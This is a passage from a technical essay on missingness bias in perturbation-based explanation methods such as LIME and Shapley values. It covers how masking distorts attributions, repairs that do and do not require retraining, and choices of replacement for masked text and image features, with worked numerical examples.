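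Deleting all nouns is harsher and more regular than LIME's random masking, so these figures don't show how far off a typical attribution is. They do show that masking text isn't neutral, even though it leaves no black squares as masking an image can, yet researchers still assume that it is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) says that grey or black fills add artificial signals to an image, but assumes that a mask token removes a word's meaning without any such side effect.

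### Measuring the drift

Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predicted classes, a measure of how evenly the predictions are spread. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions directly. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs for which the model predicts class $c$, and $q_c$ the same share for masked inputs, with each feature masked independently at a fixed probability. The bias is

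$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero if masking leaves the class shares unchanged. Suppose a classifier splits clean scans 50/50 between "tumour" and "healthy", and masked scans 20/80. The divergence is

$$0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} = -0.183 + 0.376 \approx 0.19$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. When the clean predictions are evenly spread, as here, this number equals the fall in entropy, so the two measures agree.

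Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that on RTE, a task with only two answers, the share of Qwen3.8-27B's most frequent answer rose from 51% on intact items to 90% on items without nouns. These shares imply a divergence of at least 0.35 nats, nearly twice that of the imaginary scanner.

The formula uses only predicted classes, so anyone can compute it for a closed model, even one that returns only text. But it misses large changes in scores that don't change any predicted class. It also misses changes in predicted classes that cancel out. For example, if masking turned half of the "tumour" predictions into "healthy" and an equal number of "healthy" ones into "tumour", the divergence would be zero.

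### The three-patch scan with drift

Suppose now that each patch masked in black lowers the classifier's tumour score for the three-patch scan by 1, biasing the result towards "healthy". The classifier is otherwise unchanged.

| Visible patches | Score without drift | Score with drift | Probability of "tumour" with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 5% |
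| 3 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 95% |

The Shapley values were 4, −1 and 0, and are now 5, 0 and 1. Patch 2 shows healthy-looking tissue, which counts against a tumour, but revealing it also removes a black square, and the two effects cancel. Patch 3 is irrelevant but gets a credit of 1 because revealing it also removes a black square. The values still add up correctly to 6, which is the full scan's score of 3 minus the empty scan's score of −3, so the arithmetic does not reveal the error.

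Every value rose by exactly 1, and this is no accident. Let $h(m)$ be the drift when $m$ of the $d$ features are masked, with $h(0) = 0$, so that the distorted score of a set $S$ is $v(S) + h(d - |S|)$. In the orderings that a Shapley value averages over, each feature is equally likely to take any of the $d$ positions. If it comes in position $k$, the number of masked features falls from $d-k+1$ to $d-k$. The drift therefore adds

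$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\bigl[h(d-k) - h(d-k+1)\bigr] = \frac{h(0)-h(d)}{d} = -\frac{h(d)}{d}$$

to the value. All the intermediate terms cancel, and the result is the same for every feature. In the scan, $h(3) = -3$, so each patch gains 1.

Drift of this kind doesn't change the differences between features' scores. Patch 1 scores 5 more than patch 2 with or without the drift, so a reader can still trust the order from most positive to most negative. But the scores no longer reliably show which features counted against the output or which ones didn't matter. Ranking features by absolute size is also unreliable, since patch 2 falls from second place to last. LIME behaves the same way when it uses every mask and doesn't cap the number of features, although the amount by which all the scores shift then depends on its weights.

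The shift is also equal only for the score to which the drift was added. If we explain the probability of "tumour" instead, the three patches get 0.58, −0.13 and 0 without drift, and 0.83, 0 and 0.07 with it. The increases are 0.25, 0.13 and 0.07, because softmax turns the same change in score into different changes in probability.

Real drift also depends on which features are masked, as the crossword patterns show. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) points out that Shapley values and LIME are linear in the model's outputs on masked inputs. The attribution of a distorted score therefore equals the attribution of the undistorted score plus the attribution of the drift. If hiding patch 3 lowered the score by 5 and hiding the others caused no drift, the Shapley values would be 4, −1 and 5, and the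 irrelevant patch would rank above the tumour.

### When losing confidence is correct

A model behaves sensibly if it becomes less sure of a tumour when the tumour is hidden, so falling confidence is not by itself evidence of bias. A critic of all these experiments could object that the models are responding properly to missing evidence. Covert and colleagues define a proper response as the probability of the label given only the visible features, $p(y \mid x_S)$.

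This standard has a consequence that can be tested. For masks chosen without regard to the input, the correct probabilities must average out to the overall frequency of the class:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y \mid X_S)\bigr] = p(y)$$

If 30% of the scans in a collection show a tumour, the correct tumour probabilities for masked scans also average 30%, however many patches are hidden. Hiding patches may lower the probability for scans with a tumour, but it must then raise the probability for healthy scans enough to keep the average the same. If the model's average prediction changes as patches are hidden, masking has biased its predictions.

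Predicted classes don't obey this rule, so the KL divergence can be above zero even when the model has made no mistake. With every patch hidden, the correct probability of a tumour is 30% for every scan, so the best single prediction is always "healthy". The class shares then go from 70/30 to 100/0, a divergence of 0.36 nats. For unbalanced classes, it is safer to compare the average probability if the API returns it. The language results need similar care, because two sentences without nouns may really leave open whether one implies the other, and a model that mostly answers "neither" is not necessarily misjudging them.

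Some experiments are more decisive because they hold the lost information constant. LIME's explanation can change with the fill colour, for example, even though every colour hides the squares equally. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ran a similar test on text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They removed the same randomly chosen tokens from inputs to BERT, an older language model, in several ways. On film reviews, accuracy fell by up to 10 points more when they replaced the tokens' internal vectors with zeros than when they replaced the tokens with a mask token, a difference that lost information can't explain.

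To measure how much information masking leaves, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). ResNet-50, which gets 76.68% of intact photographs right, fell to 0.5%. The same design trained from scratch on masked photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the original accuracy, so lost information explains at most 13 of the 76 points that the ordinary network lost. But the comparison involves two different networks, so it can't show how the first one should have scored any particular masked image.

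Decker and colleagues use calibration to separate the two effects. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. A model that responds properly to missing evidence stays calibrated on masked inputs because its confidence falls by as much as its accuracy. The team tested image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with blacked-out regions and measured calibration error with a form of KL divergence that is zero for perfect calibration. At the worst mask rate, this error was 0.42 for ResNet-50 and 0.26 for a vision transformer.

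They also show how the error enters an explanation. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which seeing the features in $S$ reduces the model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives the correct label), compared with seeing nothing. Then

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The middle term, the mutual information, measures how much the model's output on $S$ reveals about the label. Ideally, it would be the only term. The last term is the calibration error on inputs that show only $S$. The first term compares the true class frequencies with the model's prediction for a fully masked input. If half of all scans show a tumour, this term is 0 for the undistorted three-patch classifier, which predicts a 50% chance of a tumour for a fully masked scan, and 0.86 for the distorted one, which predicts 5%.

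The decomposition applies to averages over a dataset. For a single explanation, Decker and colleagues give only an upper limit on the mean squared error, and it is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence the limit is at least 4.9, but two sets of Shapley values for a probability can't differ by more than 4 on that measure.

Hase and colleagues consider a more radical objection. For a particular trained model, they write, there is no ambiguity about why its confidence dropped: someone replaced the features, and this is how the model responds to the replacement. On that view, a distorted attribution is faithful because the distortion is part of how the model behaves.

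They reply that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned to treat as evidence. They imagine a classifier trained on single words to recognise positive and negative sentiment. To explain its prediction for a word, the user replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The classifier's output for that token depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights, so every explanation that uses the token as its point of comparison also depends largely on them.

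The reply is convincing for users who want to know what a model treats as evidence, but it assumes that the masked inputs wouldn't occur in real use. Someone who wants to know how a closed model handles redacted documents, for example, should keep the distortion in the explanation, because the documents people give the model will have black bars too.

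## Which repairs require retraining or redesigning the model?

The most direct way to reduce missingness bias is to change the model. Developers can train it on masked inputs or alter the network so that it skips missing features. Both have worked well in experiments, but users of a closed model can rarely try either.

### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For every input in a training batch, they add a masked copy with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Masks based on real attributions would better match how the model is used later, but computing each attribution can take hundreds or thousands of passes through the model.

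Hase and colleagues tested the method on BERT with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. On inputs with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens masked, the specially trained models were up to 22.9 points more robust than ordinary ones. For these models, the choice of replacement made almost no difference, although zeroed vectors still did 2.2 points worse than the best alternative when 80% of the tokens were masked. Across six datasets, the training reduced accuracy on intact inputs by an average of 0.7 points.

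Training of this kind aims at the proper response to missing evidence, the probability of the label given only the visible features. It minimises the average loss over labelled inputs and random masks:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[-\log f_y(x_S)\bigr]$$

Suppose 70% of the scans with the same visible patches show a tumour. A model that gives them all a tumour probability of $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The same holds for every set of visible features, so the best possible model outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$. This argument assumes that the masks are independent of the input. If the mask's position or outline reveals the class, the model will learn to use that too.

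Explanations can look worse after the training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing them reduced an ordinary model's confidence by 55.8 points and a specially trained model's by only 31.6. The researchers argue that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme on unfamiliar inputs, so the larger drop is no reason to prefer the ordinary model's explanations.

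Results were similar for images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with half their patches blacked out. Masking then changed its predictions much less. On the test where LIME's ranking had been indistinguishable from a random one, the network's own explanation now came first. Training took about 20 hours on four V100 graphics processors.

A network trained on images with patches of a fill colour can still use the outline of a filled area as evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi studied a ResNet-50 whose training had included grey patches. They covered the main object in each photograph with a mask of exactly the same shape, then cut the mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners. The network handled scattered grey well, but for classes such as sunglasses it still appeared to identify the object from its silhouette. An attribution would then give the background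 a score for evidence that came from the mask.

Recent projects build masking into training more deeply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained from the start to restore masked tokens. Training masks anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a text, so it should cover inputs like those that LIME and Kernel SHAP create by random masking. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion. On average, it scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The paper argues that masking works best during this initial training because fine-tuning only rearranges representations that the model has already formed.

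*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network that learns to select a small set of features sufficient for its own prediction. The network predicts once from the full input and again with everything outside the set masked, and training penalises any difference between the two predictions. The masked features can take fixed values, values sampled from a distribution, or values an attacker would choose to change the prediction.

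### Retraining to test an explanation

Hooker and colleagues retrain for a different purpose, which is to test how well attribution methods identify important features. In their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), they compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. They then train a new network of the same design from random weights on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the attribution method was better at identifying the important pixels.

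An experiment on artificial data illustrates the need for retraining. The data has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, so the worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. If features are removed in that order and the original model is tested on the altered data, its accuracy falls quickly, which makes the ranking look good. If the model is retrained on the altered data, accuracy holds until all 12 uninformative features are gone, which shows that the ranking is bad.

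On photographs, three popular gradient methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random rankings, and often worse. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did far better.

Retraining required a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 training runs in all. If every ImageNet run took as long as Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50, the 900 ImageNet runs alone would need 72,000 processor-hours. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) would have required 120 runs to compare eight methods, and it used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet required too much computation.

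Computing the attributions for a closed model would add to the expense, because running LIME with 1,000 masks on each of ImageNet's 1.33 million training and test images would take 1.3 billion queries. Even with those attributions, the researcher could not train a new copy of the closed model from random weights.

Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But masked training assumes that the masks don't depend on the image, and ROAR's masks do, because they come from attributions. A retrained network can learn to recognise a class from the pattern of erased pixels, so accuracy may stay high even after the useful pixels are erased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry an attribution map is.

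Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) identify another weakness of ROAR in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. For example, two images from different classes might differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution method gives the pixels scores of 1, 2 and 0, matching the differences, while another gives 2, 1 and 0. ROAR rates both methods equally, because either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart and accuracy falls only when both are removed.

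GOAR therefore changes the whole image gradually. It treats the attribution as a direction, moves the image the opposite way, adds a little noise, and uses a diffusion model (a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones) to remove artefacts. It then retrains the classifier and counts how many examples the classifier has misclassified at least once so far.

Park and colleagues compared the results with known answers from simple models such as logistic regression, whose coefficients show which features are important. On Adult, a standard table of personal records, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with one measure of agreement with the known answers. ROAR's correlation was −0.75, so it tended to give higher scores to worse explanations.

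These results are encouraging, but the problems were small, and the largest images came from CIFAR-10. Cleaning that dataset a single time took three to four minutes on a consumer graphics card, not including the retraining. GOAR also ranked plain gradients among the best methods on tabular data, perhaps partly because of the test's design, since moving against the gradient is by definition the fastest way to lower a score. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable when the aim is only to rank them.

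### Letting the model skip missing features

Some networks can process an input with parts removed, without any retraining. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a token and adds a code for its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete the tokens of the masked patches after adding the position codes. The remaining tokens keep their codes, and the masked patches don't need to be replaced with black squares.

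On half-masked photographs, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and those that changed usually moved to a related class. Masked patches are deleted, so LIME's result can't depend on a fill colour. When a mask didn't follow the patch grid, Jain and colleagues deleted every patch it touched, which removed slightly more of the image than intended.

Language models allow an equivalent operation. In a transformer, each token collects information from other tokens in proportion to attention weights. Let $s_{ij}$ be the raw score that token $i$ gives token $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if token $j$ is visible and 0 if it is masked. The weight is then

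$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{s_{ik}}}$$

An attention mask gives masked tokens zero weight and divides all the attention among the visible tokens. Hase and colleagues compared it with other ways to remove tokens, using BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Without special training, the attention mask and the ordinary mask token worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and dataset.

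Users of a text API can delete words but can't set attention weights. Deleting a word moves the later words forward, which an attention mask doesn't do. On film reviews, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than masking attention to them. RoBERTa and the other model tested are old and small, so this figure is weak evidence about the gap in current models.

Convolutional networks need more work because their filters require a complete image. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, passes the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter operates, the method fills a narrow strip inside the masked area with averages of neighbouring values, so that the filter doesn't react to a sharp edge. Near the end, the network averages its values over the whole image, and the method divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible.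 If half of the positions are masked, it divides by 0.5, which restores the average to its usual size.

As more and more patches were masked in random order, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over all mask rates, was 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey patches and 18% with black ones. LIME's explanations also overlapped more with the main object when made with layer masking. Overlap measures plausibility, but a second test also favoured layer masking. Greying out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest reduced accuracy to 33% for rankings made with layer masking, compared with 61% for grey and 70% for black. Since grey patches also disturb the network, the differences between rankings are more informative than the size of each fall.

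Built-in support for missing values doesn't always reduce missingness bias. XGBoost, a widely used program that builds prediction models from many decision trees, accepts tables with empty cells. Sridhar and colleagues found that using this feature made the bias worse on a breast cancer dataset and a dataset of fetal heart-rate recordings. This is likely because XGBoost uses gaps in the training data to learn which branch of a tree to follow when a value is missing. If the training data has no gaps, it follows a default branch, so masking many cells sends records down branches chosen without evidence from the data.

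### The access that each repair needs

| Repair | Access needed | Main cost | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking from the start of training | Control of the original training | 1.35 trillion tokens for Steerling-8B | Any access that begins with a finished model |
| Fine-tuning on masked inputs | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | More training; 0.7 points of accuracy in Hase and colleagues' tests | An API without fine-tuning |
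| ROAR | The model's design, training data and enough computing power to train it from scratch | 2,700 training runs in Hooker and colleagues' study | Any API; weights without the training data |
| GOAR | The same as ROAR, plus a diffusion model for the data | Retraining and cleaning every altered input | Any API; weights without the training data |
| Dropping patches or masking attention | Weights and control over the computation | No training; small code changes | Any API, even with fine-tuning or all logits |
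| Layer masking | Weights and control over every layer | No training; a new version of each layer | Any API, even with fine-tuning or all logits |

### A retrained model is a different model

Some of these repairs would not be preferable even if providers allowed them. Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions about a retrained model might not hold for the original, and Balasubramanian and Feizi call the retrained model only a surrogate.

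In the three-patch scan, the original classifier's Shapley values are 4, −1 and 0. Suppose patch 3 shows a swelling that always accompanies the tumour in patch 1. The original classifier doesn't use the swelling, but one trained on masked scans, where patch 1 is often hidden, learns to add 4 when either the tumour or the swelling is visible. Its Shapley values are 2, −1 and 2. Both classifiers give the full scan a score of 3, and each set of values is faithful to its own classifier. But someone who used the retrained classifier to explain the original would wrongly conclude that the swelling affected the original's score.

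Models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input, according to earlier research cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

ROAR faces the same objection. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so mainly indicates how well an attribution method finds the key features of a dataset. Hooker and colleagues concede that the evaluated model is not the one they set out to explain, but reply that if a retrained network loses accuracy, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. If accuracy holds, either the pixels were uninformative to the original or other pixels contain the same information. Testing several mask rates can help reveal this redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

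This is a reasonable defence of ROAR as a test of methods across a dataset, but it doesn't justify conclusions about what one model used. Their own artificial data provides a counterexample. Write $a$ for the strength of the signal in each of the 16 features and $d$ for the strength of a noise that all of them share. The best linear model has weights proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}\,d$$

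The 12 uninformative features have $a_i = 0$, but their weights are generally not zero. The model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative features. An attribution that assigns importance to these 12 features is therefore right about the original model. ROAR gives it a lower score because a retrained model can cancel the noise with the features that remain.

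Hase and colleagues have a better answer for masked training, which is to deploy the model that received it. There is then only one model, so the explanation describes the system that people use. They make this point against methods that judge explanations with a separate, specially trained evaluation model. Guide Labs takes the same approach with Steerling-8B. The solution is sound, but only the developer can adopt it, and the model loses some accuracy. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that the training removes every effect of random starting weights.

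Dropping patches, masking attention and layer masking largely avoid the objection. They keep the original weights and leave the computation unchanged when nothing is masked, so they explain the deployed model's own output. Jain and colleagues tested whether vision transformers would benefit from training with dropped patches and found that the retrained model behaved much like the original. Skipping features is therefore a better first choice than retraining for someone who has the weights of such a model, if a test confirms that it reduces the bias.

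### Could a fine-tuning service be enough?

If a provider still offers fine-tuning, customers who plan to use the fine-tuned copy in their product have good reason to include masked examples in the training data. Explanations of the copy will then describe the model they deploy.

A researcher who wants to explain the original model faces a harder problem. The training labels then matter. With true labels, the copy learns what the visible features reveal about the correct answer. With the original model's answers to the intact inputs as labels, the copy learns something about the original instead. If $f(X)$ is the original's output on a full input, the ideal copy outputs

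$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the model's average output over plausible values of the hidden features, which Lundberg and Lee started from but found hard to compute. Even if the API returns only text, the researcher can train a separate model to estimate this average, using sampled answers as labels.

The method has two weaknesses. A real copy only approximates this average, and the researcher can't easily measure the error on masked inputs because the true average is unknown. The average also gives credit to features the original ignores. In the scan with the swelling, patch 3 still predicts the original classifier's output when patch 1 is hidden, so it receives a positive score. The attribution then shows how well each feature predicts the output, which may differ from how much the model uses it.

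Fine-tuning services don't make the other repairs possible. They start from a trained model, so they can't run ROAR or GOAR, which start from random weights. Dropping patches and masking attention require changes to the computation on the provider's servers. A provider could offer attention masks as an API setting without publishing its weights. This would give outsiders the most useful of these repairs without any training.

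## Can masked inputs be made more natural?

A user of a closed model can't change how it handles missing features, but can choose what to put in their place. Some replacements need only the query itself, while others need a second model, called a filler, that writes or draws something plausible in the gap. The filler can be an open-weight model on the user's own computer, so all of these methods need only ordinary queries to the API.

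### One word, five replacements

Suppose a classifier reads "The film was not good" and gives the label "negative" a probability of 95%. A researcher masks "not" and takes the drop in that probability as the word's score. The invented numbers below show how much the score can depend on what replaces "not".

| Replacement for "not" | What the classifier reads | Probability of "negative" | Score of "not" |
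|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The film was good | 4% | 91 points |
| Placeholder | The film was UNK good | 30% | 65 points |
| Random word from another review | The film was popcorn good | 20% | 75 points |
| The filler's first choice | The film was very good | 2% | 93 points |
| Average over the filler's choices | Five different sentences | 22% | 73 points |

Deletion happens to leave a grammatical sentence here, but with the opposite meaning. Deleting "good" instead would leave a fragment. A placeholder keeps the gap visible, but the classifier may react to the placeholder. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of how language models infer personality from text, masks words with an underscore because unrelated replacement words would bring their own associations, and deletion would push together words that don't belong together. It also merges neighbouring underscores into one.

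Averages are the usual neutral replacement for masked values in tables and images, but they can be impossible or introduce bias. For example, an average could give a patient a smoking status of 0.3, when the only real values are 0 and 1. Jain and colleagues found that masking images with the average colour of ImageNet photographs, a grey, gave nearly the same bias as masking with black. Sridhar and colleagues tried average colours for images, column averages for tables and deletion for text, and found the results inconsistent across datasets. Words can be averaged only as vectors inside the model, and a text API doesn't accept vectors.

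### Averaging over plausible words

The last row of the table uses input marginalisation, a method that Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed for text. BERT, which learned to guess hidden words, reads the sentence with word $i$ masked and gives every word $w$ in its vocabulary a probability $q(w \mid x_{-i})$. The classifier $f$ then scores the sentence with each candidate in the gap, and the method averages the scores:

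$$v(x_{-i}) = \sum_w q(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Say the filler proposes "very" (40%), "really" (20%), "pretty" (20%), "not" (15%) and "never" (5%), and the classifier's probabilities of "negative" for the five sentences are 2%, 3%, 10%, 95% and 90%. The average is

$$0.4(0.02) + 0.2(0.03) + 0.2(0.10) + 0.15(0.95) + 0.05(0.90) \approx 0.22$$

Kim and colleagues compare log-odds instead of probabilities. In their units, where each step of 1 doubles the odds, "not" scores about 6.1.

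One example shows the problem that the averaging in input marginalisation is meant to fix. A classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing a comma with BERT's padding token lowered this to 89.0%, so the comma seemed to matter. Replacing it with "a", a plausible word in that position, gave 97.7%. Across 500 explanations of film reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token.

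Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words one at a time, up to 20% of each sentence, and measured the area under the classifier's confidence curve. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly and the area is small. The area was 0.497 with input marginalisation, 0.517 with a placeholder for unknown words and 0.528 with the padding token.

### Is it better than deleting the word?

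BERT supplied the replacement words in that test, as it does in input marginalisation itself. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the comparison and added plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out. When BERT replaced the top words, input marginalisation scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When the researchers deleted the top words instead, deletion scored better, with 0.424 against 0.473. In both tests, the better score went to the method that removed words in the same way as the test, and this was also true when RoBERTa supplied the words.

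ROAR, the retraining test, did not favour input marginalisation either. After the top 10% of words in each method's ranking were removed, retrained classifiers reached 74.6% accuracy for deletion and 76.2% for input marginalisation. Because a larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking, this was a small but significant advantage for deletion. The other five comparisons showed no significant difference.

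Pham and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that there was little to repair: deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on their three datasets. The other is a flaw in the average itself. Let $q_i$ be the filler's probability for the original word, and $\bar f$ the average score over all the other candidates. Then

$$f(x) - v(x_{-i}) = (1 - q_i)\,\bigl(f(x) - \bar f\bigr)$$

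If the filler gives the original word a probability of 98%, that word can never score more than 2 points, however much the classifier relies on it. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 99.97%. Using log-odds loosens the limit for very confident classifiers, since a fall from 99.99% to 98% is a large change in odds. Even so, "hot" scored close to zero, and it still did each of the three times Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer. This problem is common, because BERT predicted the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time.

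Unlike masks that hide one word, LIME's masks delete about half the words at once. This lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, partly because information was lost and partly because the text was so broken. When Pham and colleagues filled every gap with BERT's first choice, LIME's rankings did slightly but consistently better under ROAR. The rankings agreed no better with the words people had highlighted, but such agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. So deletion is a reasonable default for masks that hide one word, and filling the gaps is worth the trouble when they hide many.

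Fluency alone is a poor basis for choosing a filler, because a fluent replacement can preserve the evidence it was meant to remove. For example, a filler might replace "not" with "hardly". McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five ways of editing a text to change a BERT classifier's answer. Large language models wrote the most natural edits but often failed to change the answer, while older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals succeeded more often.

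### Masking whole sentences

Some researchers avoid broken text by choosing larger features. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, argue that masking words gives complex classifiers such as BERT out-of-distribution inputs, so they mask sentences instead. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also uses sentences, on the grounds that a sentence is the smallest complete proposition. A letter with one sentence removed usually still reads like a letter, without any filler. The drawback is that the method can identify which sentence mattered but not which word within it, such as a "not".

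A researcher can also choose more carefully which words to mask together. In *Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, Hwang, Lee and Lee select the subsets with a policy, whereas LIME draws them at random. A policy that favoured subsets that still read as sentences would avoid many of the fragments that LIME sends to the closed model.

### Painting over parts of an image

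For images, an inpainting network can fill the masked region based on its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, hid the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still identified the species. The classifier was right for 26.4% of the photographs when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out and 8.9% when they inpainted it. Random noise hid the bird even better, at 4.4%, but it looks nothing like a photograph.

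Inpainting helped most with LIME's masked images. With grey superpixels, about a fifth of the images were classified as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. With inpainting, the predictions were spread almost evenly across classes. For a photograph of a freight car, one classifier gave the correct class a probability of 83%, which fell to 0.3% when grey covered parts of the background, even though the car was still visible.

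Inpainting improved the explanations less than it improved the images. The error rate for locating the object from LIME's scores was 28.1% when masked regions were filled with grey and 26.6% with inpainting. A second measure, based on cropping the image to its most important part, showed no real difference. Inpainting did make LIME's results more consistent across random sets of masks, though grey was often more consistent for birds and medium-sized objects.

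*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compares six fills within one method, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's answer. The search needs gradients, so only the fills can be used with an API. The strongest inpainter came first on the cropping measure but last at locating objects, with an error of 57.0% against 53.1% for the average colour. Drawing a box in the middle of every image gave an error of 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that a method designed to find small regions shouldn't match the large boxes people draw around objects. That is fair, but the case for inpainting then rests on fewer tests.

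### What should removal mean?

The zero score for "hot" is defensible. Next to "air balloons", the word adds no information, so averaging the model's output over plausible replacements should hardly change it. Whether the zero score is a flaw depends on what it means to remove a feature, which researchers have debated for years.

Independent replacement, which Kernel SHAP uses, ignores the visible features when it draws values for the hidden ones. Papers also call it marginal, interventional or off-manifold. Conditional replacement, also called observational or on-manifold, draws only values that could occur alongside the visible ones. The "manifold" is the set of realistic inputs among all possible ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of replacement are equal in general only if the features are independent. Input marginalisation and inpainting aim for conditional replacement.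 Inserting the word "popcorn" from another review is an example of independent replacement.

Suppose scans have two features: $x_1$ is 1 if there is a tumour, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is swelling. Half of all scans have both, and the other half have neither. Model A computes $x_1$ and ignores the swelling. Model B computes $5x_1 - 4x_2$. Both return 1 for every scan with a tumour and 0 for every scan without one, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs on real scans. The table gives explanations for a scan with both features.

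| | A, independent | A, conditional | B, independent | B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score, tumour visible | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Score, swelling visible | 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Score, both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of tumour | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of swelling | 0 | 0.25 | −2 | 0.25 |

The two columns for model A come from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Conditional replacement gives half the credit to swelling, which model A never uses. Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. The inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relationships in the patient's body, and finding the effect of one input means setting it while leaving the others alone. They therefore consider independent replacement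 the right quantity, whereas Lundberg and Lee saw it as an approximation, and they warn against "improving" it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees that the conditional approach conflates correlation with causation and rejects it for correlated features.

The two columns for model B show why others disagree. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that many formulas can behave identically on real data, and that only independent replacement gives them different explanations. Independent replacement gets the 2.5 and the −2 by querying scans that show a tumour without swelling, or swelling without a tumour. Such scans never occur, so the model was not trained on them and its responses may be accidental.

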